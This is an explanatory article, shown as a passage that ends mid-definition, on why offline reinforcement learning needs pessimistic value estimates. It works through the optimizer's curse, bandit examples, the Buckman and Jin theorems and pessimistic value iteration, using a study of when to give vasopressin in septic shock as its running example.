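# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: why some is needed and how much is safe when nothing can be tested

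## Learning to act from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, and cannot try anything out before it goes into use. This is called batch reinforcement learning in older papers and fixed-dataset policy optimization in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020).

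A fixed dataset covers some actions well and others hardly at all, but the learner has to compare them all. Much of the theory since 2020 therefore concerns pessimism, which means lowering an estimate when little data supports it. Buckman and colleagues argued for it, and Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved that for one class of problems a pessimistic method comes close to the best guarantee any method could give. How much pessimism to use is less settled. The obvious approach is to try several amounts and keep the one that works best, but this requires trials that the offline setting doesn't allow.

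Hospitals face this problem when treating septic shock, in which an infection drives a patient's blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but nobody knows the best time to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used the electronic records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin.

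### States, actions and values

The study divided each patient's stay into up to 120 one-hour steps. The *state* is the description of the patient at a given step, here 14 measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the choice to start vasopressin now or not. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the learner maximises the total reward, whether or not it is a good summary of what doctors want. Here the reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, serum lactate, norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, report that a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. They also warn that the small rewards can add up over many hours until they outweigh the penalty for death.

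A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. One example is "Start vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose passes 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute", one of the simple rules that Kalimouttou and colleagues used for comparison. The *value* of a policy is the total reward from following it, averaged over the chance events that may affect the patient. Many authors also discount later rewards. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a point earned a day from now counts for about 0.79 of a point today.

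States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This is a strong assumption for a patient. Two people with the same 14 readings may be in quite different conditions if one is improving and the other is getting worse, but a policy based only on the readings must treat them alike.

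The simplest Markov decision process has one state and one decision. It is called the *multi-armed bandit*, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The learner picks an action, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Theorists like it because they can study how to choose between uncertain estimates without the complications of making decisions over time.

Those complications come from the way a learner computes values. Most of them build values backwards: an action is worth the reward that it brings in this hour plus the discounted value of wherever the patient stands an hour later. The Bellman equation puts this in symbols:

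$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\,V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. $V(s')$ is the value of following the policy from $s'$ onwards. If the learner is looking for the best policy, $V(s')$ is the largest $Q$ among the actions available in $s'$. The computation starts at the last hour, after which there is no more reward to collect, and works back to the first.

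An error in the estimated value of a state late in the stay also distorts the estimates for earlier hours. Suppose a state at hour 10 has a true value of 4, but only two patients in the records reached it. Both did well, so the learner estimates its value at 9. If an action at hour 9 leads to this state half of the time, the learner will overrate that action by 0.99 × 0.5 × 5, or about 2.5 points. This happens even if the records hold thousands of patients who received the action, because the error comes from the sparse data at hour 10. Small errors also accumulate: an overestimate of 0.1 at each of 120 hours adds up, after discounting, to about 7 points at the first hour, which is more than a third of the penalty for a death. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary supervised learning, where each example comes with an observed answer. A reinforcement learner uses its own estimates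 as the answers for earlier steps, so its biases compound.

The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset. In the hospital case, it is whatever the doctors were doing. *Suboptimality*, which papers on bandits call regret, is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that the learner chose. An offline learner cannot compute it because both values are unknown, so theorists instead prove upper limits on it that hold with high probability.

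### Why online learners can afford to be wrong

The best-known successes of reinforcement learning are online. The learner acts, sees the result, adjusts its estimates and acts again, usually in a game or a simulator. Jin and colleagues note that such training often takes millions to billions of interactions. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* why this approach does not carry over to medicine. Accurate simulators of human beings are hard to build, so the learner would have to train on real patients, who would bear the consequences of its early mistakes. Randomised trials do experiment on patients, under supervision, but they typically compare a few treatment plans, and a rule that can change the treatment every hour has vastly more possible versions.

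Online learning can correct an overestimate that offline learning leaves in place. Suppose that for some group of patients early vasopressin is worth 4 points and waiting is worth 6, but the learner believes early vasopressin is worth 9. An online learner gives the drug early, sees results that average about 4, lowers its estimate, and soon switches to waiting. Some patients get the worse treatment along the way, but the learner corrects its mistake because it tests the action it overrated. An offline learner with the same belief puts early vasopressin in its policy, and nothing in its training contradicts the estimate of 9. The first evidence against that estimate arrives when the policy is treating people. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, another study that learned from hospital records, describes it as common for policies to perform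 well during development and fail once deployed.

For an online learner the more stubborn error is an underestimate. If a good action happens to turn out badly on its first few trials, a learner that always takes the highest estimate may never return to it, and the estimate then stays wrong for good. This is why online methods add a bonus for uncertainty. A standard rule called UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"), which Rawat (2026) describes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, handles rewards between 0 and 1 by adding

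$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N}}$$

to an action's average reward, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $N$ is the number of times that the learner has tried the action. At round 1,000, an action with ten trials gets a bonus of 1.18, and one with 500 trials gets 0.17. The bonus sends the learner towards what it knows least about. If the action is good, the learner has found something useful, and if it is bad, the learner finds that out and the bonus shrinks.

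In offline learning, a bonus would still push the policy towards poorly known actions, but no new observations would follow to correct it. Jin and colleagues flip the sign of the bonus, which turns it into a penalty.

### Coverage

An offline learner's risk of error depends on *coverage*, which is how well the dataset represents the states a given policy would reach and the actions it would take. Coverage depends on the policy as well as the dataset, so the same hospital records may cover the doctors' usual decisions thoroughly but a new treatment rule badly.

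Theorists often measure coverage with a ratio. For every state and action, they divide the probability that the policy visits that combination by its probability in the data, then take the largest result. If a policy gives a certain treatment in a certain state on 20% of its steps, and that combination makes up 1% of the data, the ratio there is 20. If the data never contain the combination, the ratio is infinite. *Single-policy coverage* requires a finite ratio for one policy, usually the best one. *All-policy coverage* requires a single finite limit on the ratio for every policy, which is far harder to satisfy. Che uses Go as an example: almost every position is reachable under some policy, so a dataset would have to contain almost every position. Spreading the data evenly over all positions would keep the ratio finite, but the ratio would grow with the number of positions, and so would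 the amount of data needed.

In the vasopressin study, 25% of the patients whose records trained the rule had received the drug. When Kalimouttou and colleagues applied the rule to 10,217 patients in three other collections of records, it recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas their doctors had given it to 31%. The rule and the doctors agreed that 2,362 patients should have the drug at some point, but only 338 of these patients received it in the hour that the rule recommended. This disagreement doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. The data provide some evidence about it, because many patients did receive vasopressin, but few of their records show what happens when doctors follow the rule's timing.

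A rough count shows that the records cover few of the possible patient states. Dividing each of the 14 measurements into just three levels, low, middle and high, gives 4,782,969 possible states. The 3,608 training patients supply at most 432,960 patient-hours, so at least nine in ten states would have no data, even before the data are divided by action. The shortage is less severe than this suggests because many of those combinations never occur in a living patient, but three levels is also a crude description of blood pressure, and finer levels would create more states. This dataset is not unusually small. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a similar study of steroid treatment, used 3,070 patients for training and testing.

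### How far an average can be from the truth

To lower its estimates where data are sparse, a learner needs a measure of how sparse they are. This measure usually comes from a *confidence bound*, a limit on the true value that holds with a stated high probability.

Take a bandit with $k$ actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the dataset holds $n$ independent observations of one of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that their average exceeds the true mean by more than $\varepsilon$: that chance is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The learner wants its bounds to hold for all $k$ actions together, with a total failure probability of at most $\delta$. It can allow each action a share of $\delta/k$, because the chance that at least one bound fails is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$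 equal to $\delta/k$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The average minus this margin is a *lower confidence bound*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action's true mean is at or above its bound. Jiang and Xie state the inequality for a single average and for errors in both directions, so their version has a 2 inside the logarithm but is otherwise nearly the same.

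With 1,000 actions and a failure probability of 5%, $\ln(k/\delta)$ is about 9.9. For an action with one observation, the margin is 2.23. Even if that observation was a perfect 1, the lower bound is −1.23, which is uninformative because rewards cannot be below 0. For an action with 10,000 observations, the margin is 0.022. An average of 0.6 then has a lower bound of about 0.578, so this action ranks above the one with a single perfect reward. Halving the margin takes four times the data. The margin first drops below 1 at five observations and below 0.1 at 496.

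The number of actions matters much less. With two actions instead of 1,000, the margin for one observation is still 1.36. Buckman and colleagues extend the formula to many states by counting every pair of state and action as a separate case and multiplying by $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest total that discounted rewards between 0 and 1 can reach. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of pairs, even millions of pairs increase the margin only modestly. The bigger problem is that the observations are divided among the pairs, so $n$ is tiny or zero for most of them.

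Real records also do not fully meet the assumptions behind the margin. Successive hours from one patient are not independent, although both Buckman and colleagues and Jiang and Xie treat the steps as independent draws to simplify the analysis. When a neural network estimates the values, each estimate also depends on data from similar states, so a count of exact matches no longer measures how much data supports it. The margin also allows only for chance, while doctors act on things that the record leaves out, such as the source of an infection. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could account for all of the lower mortality they found among patients treated as the rule advised, if it raised both the likelihood of such treatment and the risk of death by a little over 45%. A larger dataset with the same omission would shrink the margin without reducing that error.

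## Why the policy with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated

The simplest offline learner estimates the value of every policy from the data and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Buckman and colleagues call this approach *naive*, because it treats a limited dataset as if it fully described the environment. A policy can rank first because it is good or because chance in the data raised its estimate. The more policies the learner compares, the more likely it is that chance has greatly raised at least one estimate.

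### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of its examples, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so people who choose that option get 0.85 less than they expected, on average. The average shortfall is about 2.0 with 30 such options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

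*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about the paper, gives a short proof. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $v_i$ its estimate. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$v_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; v_m - \mu_m$$

because $v_k$ is at least as large as $v_m$, and $\mu_k$ is no larger than $\mu_m$. The right side averages zero over many possible datasets, since the estimates are unbiased and the identity of the best option does not depend on the data. The left side must therefore average zero or more. It averages more than zero if there is any chance that the wrong option comes top.

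The errors in any single policy's estimate cancel out over many datasets. But the learner selects that policy mainly in the datasets where its estimate is high, and in those datasets the errors are mostly positive.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. Noisier estimates move further towards the prior average, so a lucky result based on little data may no longer rank first. If the prior is accurate, the disappointment is zero on average. According to the blog post, people's priors are usually vaguer than the true distribution, in which case some of the bias remains.

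Disappointment is different from loss. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse concerns an over-optimistic estimate and does not imply a bad decision. When all three options are worth zero, no other choice would have been better. *Valuing Winners* (2026) also separates the two problems, and finds that the best correction depends on which of them the decision-maker wants to solve. Figures from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) show how they come apart as the true values of the three options move further from each other:

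| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option | Minimum average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.06 |

The last column is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the gap, which is the least that a wrong choice can lose. Disappointment is greatest when the options are equal, but the loss is then zero. The loss peaks when the options differ by roughly as much as the typical error, because a wrong choice loses little when the gap is smaller and is unlikely when the gap is larger.

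*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the value of a chosen policy can be greatly overestimated even when choosing it does no harm. The paper simulates assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, in a setting where no assignment can beat a random one. A published method that relies on fitted models both to choose the assignments and to judge them still estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% that published studies had estimated for real refugees. The choice did the simulated refugees no harm, because if no assignment beats the average, none falls below it either. Choosing with one half of the data and judging with the other does not reliably fix the overestimate, because the models fitted to each half may be wrong in the same direction. One of the teams behind the published studies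 has since established real gains with a method that does not rely on a model.

### From wrong estimates to lost value

Buckman and colleagues proved a limit on the loss from choosing by imperfect scores. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its score. The best option is $x^*$, and the option with the highest score is $\hat x$. The options may be policies or anything else, and the scores may come from any source. Their Theorem 1 is

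$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big) + \sup_x \big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \big)$$

The left side is the loss. The infimum (inf) is the smallest result any option gives, and the supremum (sup) is the largest.

To prove it, let $e$ be the overestimate of the chosen option, so that its true value is its score minus $e$. No option $x$ has a higher score than the chosen one, so the chosen option's true value is at least $\hat f(x) - e$. The loss is therefore at most

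$$f(x^*) - \hat f(x) + e$$

and $e$ cannot exceed the largest overestimate of any option. Since all this holds for every $x$, it holds for the one that makes $f(x^*) - \hat f(x)$ smallest. Adding and subtracting $f(x)$ then splits that difference into two parts: how much worse $x$ is than the best option, and how far the score of $x$ falls below its true value.

The theorem treats underestimates and overestimates very differently. One good option with a fair score is enough to make the infimum small, even if the learner badly underrates everything else, including the best option. The supremum covers every option, so one overrated option anywhere can make it large. Three options show the difference:

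| Option | True value | Score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 11 |

If only A and B are available, the learner picks B and loses 1 point, although it underrated the best option by 8. The theorem's limit is also 1, the sum of an infimum of 1 and a supremum of 0. If C is also available, the learner picks C and loses 9 points. The limit again equals the loss, because the infimum is now −2 and the supremum is 11.

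An overrated option does no harm if another option outscores it. Suppose the third option is instead D, with a true value of −10 and a score of 5. The learner overrates D by 15 points, which is more than it overrated C, but B still has the highest score and the loss is still 1. The theorem's limit, however, rises to 16, because the supremum includes D even though the learner never picks it. The actual loss may therefore be far smaller than the theorem's limit.

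### A bandit with 1,000 actions

Buckman and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bandit problem that has 1,000 actions. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01. The reward is otherwise 0. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each bad action.

The good action's average will be close to 0.99. It will almost certainly fall short of 1, since the chance of 10,000 wins in a row is about 2 in $10^{44}$. A bad action has only one trial, so its average is either 0 or 1. The chance that at least one of the 999 shows a perfect record is

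$$1 - 0.99^{999} \approx 0.99996$$

About ten of them typically do. The naive learner picks one of these, estimates its reward as 1, and earns 0.01 on average, which is 0.98 less than the good action. Picking one of the 1,000 actions uniformly at random would earn slightly more, about 0.011. Choosing actions as often as they appear in the dataset would earn 0.90.

More trials of the bad actions would help a great deal, but even a million trials of the good action would not, because the learner already estimates that action accurately. With two trials of each bad action, the chance that at least one has a perfect record falls to about 10%, and with three it falls to 0.1%. The chance falls this quickly only because the bad actions pay out so rarely. If they paid out half of the time, ten trials of each would still leave a 62% chance that at least one had a perfect record.

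The overestimate reduces the learner's reward in this example because the poorly observed actions are bad. If all 1,000 actions gave a reward of 1 half of the time, the naive learner would still expect 1 and receive only 0.5 on average, but no other action would do better. In the original example, ranking the actions by their lower confidence bounds would almost always select the good one.

### Why errors that average zero do not cancel

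Jin and colleagues split the loss into exact parts, where Theorem 1 gives only a limit. They consider a problem with $H$ steps and define the error at step $h$ as

$$\iota_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \,\big|\, s_h = s,\, a_h = a\,\big] - \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

This compares the learner's estimate $\hat Q_h$ with the figure it would have reached if it had known the true rewards and transitions at that step, while keeping its own estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ of what comes later. The error is negative when the learner overestimates. Their Lemma 3.1 then gives the suboptimality of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ as the sum of three terms:

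$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) ={}& -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big] && \text{(spurious correlation)} \\
&+ \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big] && \text{(intrinsic uncertainty)} \\
&+ \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\langle \hat Q_h(s_h,\cdot),\, \pi^*_h(\cdot\,|\,s_h) - \hat\pi_h(\cdot\,|\,s_h)\rangle\big] && \text{(optimization error)}
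\end{aligned}
$$

The *spurious correlation* is the total overestimation along the learned policy's path. The *intrinsic uncertainty* is the total underestimation along the path of the best policy, $\pi^*$. The *optimization error* is how much higher the learner's estimates are for the best policy's actions than for the learned policy's actions. This term is zero or negative if the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

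In the 1,000-action bandit, the chosen action has an estimate of 1 and a true value of 0.01, so the spurious correlation is 0.99. The intrinsic uncertainty is close to zero, because the learner knows the good action's value almost exactly. The optimization error is about 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. The three terms add up to the loss of 0.98, nearly all of which comes from the spurious correlation.

The name refers to the learned policy and the errors coming from the same data. In a bandit with unbiased estimates, the overestimation of a policy chosen before seeing the dataset would average zero. The best policy doesn't depend on the dataset, so the intrinsic uncertainty averages zero. This argument doesn't apply to the learned policy, because the errors helped determine which policy was learned.

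The problem is worse when some actions have much less data than others. Jin and colleagues consider a bandit in which every action has a true mean of zero and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for an action with $N$ observations then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1 for a single observation and 0.01 for 10,000. If nine actions have 10,000 observations each and a tenth has one, the tenth has the highest estimate in nearly half of all datasets, and in those datasets its estimate is too high by about 0.8 on average.

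An action can be overrated even if it appears in the data. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that actions within the data also differ in how uncertain they are, and that rarely visited states cause the same problem as rarely tried actions. The rewards don't have to be random either. They imagine a society in which good deeds make a good final outcome more likely but do not guarantee it. In a small sample, some people behave badly and still get a good outcome, and a robot that copies whatever led to the highest return may learn to behave badly.

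### A maximum at every step

In a problem with many steps, the learner repeats this selection many times, because it values each state by the highest estimate for any action available there. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the resulting bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The highest estimate is therefore too high on average, even if the estimate for each action is unbiased.

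Over a long hospital stay, this bias could become very large. Suppose that at every hour two actions are equally good and their estimates have fresh, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The higher estimate is too high by 0.28 points on average. Over 120 hours with a discount factor of 0.99, these errors make the estimate at the first hour almost 20 points too high, about as much as the penalty for a death in the vasopressin study. If the learner were evaluating one policy fixed in advance, the same errors would tend to cancel.

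The highest estimate may also belong to an action that nobody took in that state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learner then uses a value unsupported by data to update its estimates for earlier states. In the simplest case, a table of values, Rawat notes that an untried action's value may just be the random number it started with. Neural networks instead extrapolate from other states and actions, and nothing in the dataset corrects them if they extrapolate too high.

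The effect shows up in practice. Rawat describes an experiment in which two standard algorithms, trained only on a fixed dataset, both ended up worse than the policy that had collected the data, even when that policy was mediocre and only partly trained. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compared several algorithms' predicted values with a true average of −1.36 and found that the predictions were generally too high. Neural fitted Q-iteration, a naive method, overestimated strongly, and its results varied widely with its settings. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates on purpose, made the closest predictions.

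### What a naive learner needs from its data

Theorem 1 applies to offline learning if the options are policies and the scores are their estimated values. Buckman and colleagues bound the error in the estimated value of each policy $\pi$ by a number $\mu^\pi$, which they call the policy's *value uncertainty*. The bounds must hold for all policies at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. One way to compute $\mu^\pi$ is to add up the confidence margins for the states and actions that the policy would visit, discounting later ones.

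Write $v^\pi$ for the true value of a policy and $v^*$ for the value of the best one, both averaged over starting states. Theorem 2 says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ a naive learner satisfies

$$\text{SubOpt} \;\le\; \inf_\pi \big( [v^* - v^\pi] + \mu^\pi \big) + \sup_\pi \mu^\pi$$

Uncertainty enters the infimum as a possible underestimate of a policy's value and the supremum as a possible overestimate. Demonstrations from one good policy can make the infimum small, but the supremum is small only if the data give accurate estimates of the value of every policy, including treatment rules that no doctor would consider.

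In the 1,000-action bandit with a failure probability of 5%, the good action has an uncertainty of 0.023, after allowing for errors in both directions. A bad action tried only once has an uncertainty of 1, the full range of the rewards. The theorem limits the loss to 1.023, which guarantees nothing because no loss in this bandit can exceed 1. The actual loss is 0.98, close to the theorem's bound.

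Buckman and colleagues observe that nearly all existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms become naive once their data stop growing, so the theorem applies to them. They suggest that this explains why some online learners do badly when they train for many steps between new observations, because their stored experience is a fixed dataset during that time. Limited data are enough to cause the problem, even if the neural network adds no errors of its own.

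### Are real tasks like the bandit?

The loss can be low even when its upper bound is high, but Buckman and colleagues argue that on most real tasks it will be high, for two reasons. First, they think there are an enormous number of bad policies, many mediocre ones and only a few good ones. Second, they expect most policies to have high uncertainty, because there are so many states and data are expensive to collect. A naive learner will therefore probably overestimate several policies that the data cover poorly and select one of them, which will probably be bad because good policies are rare.

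Buckman and colleagues do not measure the pyramid, but researchers could. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) describes a procedure by Oller and colleagues that fills a policy network with random weights, runs it without training, and repeats this many times. The mean and spread of the resulting returns give a rough idea of how hard it is to find a good policy by random search. That difficulty may well differ between tasks. If two drugs work about equally well for most patients, most rules for choosing between them will have similar values. A naive learner would then overestimate the policy it chose but lose little by choosing it, as in the refugee simulation.

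Even where good policies are rare, a naive learner builds its policy from the action with the highest estimate in each state, rather than picking at random from the policies it overrates. Where data are plentiful, that action is usually a good one. If the policy chooses badly only in a state that one patient in 100 reaches, its average loss is at most a hundredth of the largest loss that a bad choice there can cause. The loss is much greater when an overrated action leads patients out of the well-covered states, because the policy must then keep making decisions in states with little data.

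The argument for the second reason, poor coverage, relies partly on there being far more policies than data, which is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the test environments that Buckman and colleagues used is a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves from each. It has $4^{64}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, policies that always make the same move from the same square, while the largest dataset had 200,000 recorded moves. But the learner computes the value of every policy from its estimates for just 256 combinations of square and move, and each combination would have about 780 observations if the data were spread evenly. Coverage is poor when the data are so uneven that some combinations have hardly any, however many policies there are.

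The experiments of Buckman and colleagues fit this explanation. In the grid and in four simplified Atari games, the naive method did well on data from random behaviour and badly on data from a near-optimal policy. In Freeway, one of the games, it was nearly optimal on data from a policy that acted randomly part of the time. A near-optimal policy leaves most of the alternatives untried, so the naive method can overestimate the many actions that are poorly observed in its data.

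In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had a learner explore widely without any reward, then labelled the data with the rewards of a particular task. On these datasets, standard algorithms with no adjustment for offline use matched or beat the best algorithms designed for it. Poor coverage therefore results from how people collect data, and they can avoid it in a simulator. Hospitals have much less freedom to do so, because their records come from doctors who were trying to give each patient the best treatment and had no reason to try others just to fill gaps in a dataset.

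## How an uncertainty penalty limits the loss

When the gaps in a dataset can't be filled, a pessimistic learner accounts for them by subtracting a penalty from each option's estimated value. The penalty is larger where there is less data, and the learner picks the option with the highest remaining score. If the penalties are large enough, overestimated options no longer affect the limit on the learner's loss. That limit depends on how well the data cover the best policy, or any other good one.

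### One decision

Consider a bandit. Let $r(a)$ be the true average reward of action $a$, $\hat r(a)$ its estimate, and $b(a)$ a margin for error. Suppose that every estimate is within its margin of the truth. The learner picks $\hat a$, the action with the highest lower bound $\hat r(a) - b(a)$. If $a^*$ is the best action, then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2b(a^*)$$

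The inequalities hold, from left to right, because the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, no action has a higher lower bound, and the best action's estimate is at most $b(a^*)$ too low. The learner therefore loses at most $2b(a^*)$.

This limit depends only on the best action's margin, $b(a^*)$. A naive learner with the same estimates can lose as much as $b(a^*) + b(\hat a)$, and $b(\hat a)$ is often large because the actions with the fewest records produce the most extreme averages. The penalty helps only because it differs between actions. If every action had the same number of records, the pessimistic learner would subtract the same amount from each estimate and make the same choice as the naive learner.

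The argument also works with any other action $a$ in place of the best one. As Jiang and Xie point out, this matters when the data say little about the best action. The loss is then at most

$$[\,r(a^*) - r(a)\,] + 2b(a)$$

for whichever action makes this smallest, so one good action with plenty of records is enough for a useful guarantee. The limit that Buckman and colleagues proved for naive learners also contained the largest error of any option, and here that term is gone.

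Nothing in this reasoning is special to bandits. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, give a general version for policies. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ any score that never exceeds it. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest score, its loss is

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = [V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)] + [\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)] + [\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)]$$

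The middle bracket is zero or negative because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score, and the last is zero or negative because no score exceeds the true value. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learner underrates the best policy. If rewards cannot be negative, a learner that scored every policy at zero would never overrate one, but its bound would be the best policy's full value, which no loss can exceed anyway. Scores should be as close to the true values as the data allow without exceeding them.

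The 1,000-action bandit shows how much this can help. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use Hoeffding's margin as the penalty, with $2k$ in place of $k$ inside the logarithm to allow for errors in both directions. For $k = 1{,}000$ actions and a failure probability of $\delta = 0.05$, the typical scores are:

| Action | Trials | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
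|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.967 |
| Bad action that paid out | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | −1.30 |
| Bad action that did not | 1 | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The pessimistic learner picks the good action and loses nothing, while the naive learner loses 0.98. The inequality guarantees a loss of at most 0.046. Another action would need a perfect record over about 4,860 trials to overtake the good action.

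The penalty is cruder than it needs to be, because for a bad action it exceeds the whole range of possible rewards. The good action would have ranked first even if it had failed in all 10,000 trials, because its lower bound of −0.023 would still have been the highest. If it is known that rewards cannot be negative, the learner can raise every negative bound to zero, and an action that always failed would then only tie with the untested ones.

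The example is extreme, but the naive learner can also fail on data that look favourable. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset of 500 or more records there is a bandit in which about 91% of the records come from the best action and the naive learner still loses almost 0.3 on average. With the penalty, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{(\ln N)/N}$, where $N$ is the total number of records.

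### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the method to problems with many steps in an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI. It assumes $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm sets the value of everything after the last step to zero, then works backwards. At each step $h$ it does the following for every state and action:

1. **Estimate.** It estimates the reward at this step plus the value $\hat V_{h+1}$ of the next state. With a table of states, this is an average over the matching records.
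2. **Subtract the penalty.** It lowers the estimate by $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, which is larger where there is less data.
3. **Truncate.** It raises negative scores to zero and lowers any score above $H-h+1$ to that number, which is the most reward that the remaining steps can bring.
4. **Choose.** In each state, it puts the action with the highest score into the policy.
5. **Step back.** The score of that action becomes $\hat V_h(s)$, the value of the state in the calculation for step $h-1$.

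Without the penalty, this would be ordinary value iteration, the method that a naive learner uses.

A two-step example shows how penalties on later actions affect the estimated values of earlier ones. Suppose 800 patients arrive in the same condition. Half get a drug early and half wait. All those who wait then get the usual treatment, and 60% of them survive. Of those who get the drug early, 396 then get the usual treatment, and 30% of them survive. The other four get a rare treatment and all survive, but they were lucky, because its true survival rate is also 30%. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. There are five combinations of state and action, so Hoeffding's margin with a 5% failure probability is about $1.63/\sqrt{n}$ for a combination with $n$ records.

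| Step | Decision | Records | Estimate | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Usual treatment after waiting | 400 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Usual treatment after early drug | 396 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Rare treatment after early drug | 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 1 | Wait | 400 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 1 | Early drug | 400 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

A naive learner estimates the early drug's value at 1.00 because its calculation assumes the rare treatment will follow. The resulting policy gives both, and 30% of patients survive. PEVI lowers the rare treatment's estimated value to 0.19, so the error from having data on only four patients doesn't inflate the value of the early drug. Survival rises to 60% because PEVI's policy waits at the first step instead of giving that drug.

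PEVI gives waiting a value of 0.44, below its true value of 0.60, because it subtracts a penalty at both steps. In a longer problem, more penalties add up.

### Why the overestimates drop out

PEVI's guarantee depends on the penalty being large enough. Let $\hat T_h(s,a)$ be the estimate from the first line of the algorithm, and let $T_h(s,a)$ be the figure that the learner would get if it knew the true rewards and transitions at that step but kept its own $\hat V_{h+1}$. Jin and colleagues call the penalty an *uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

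$$\big|\hat T_h(s,a) - T_h(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

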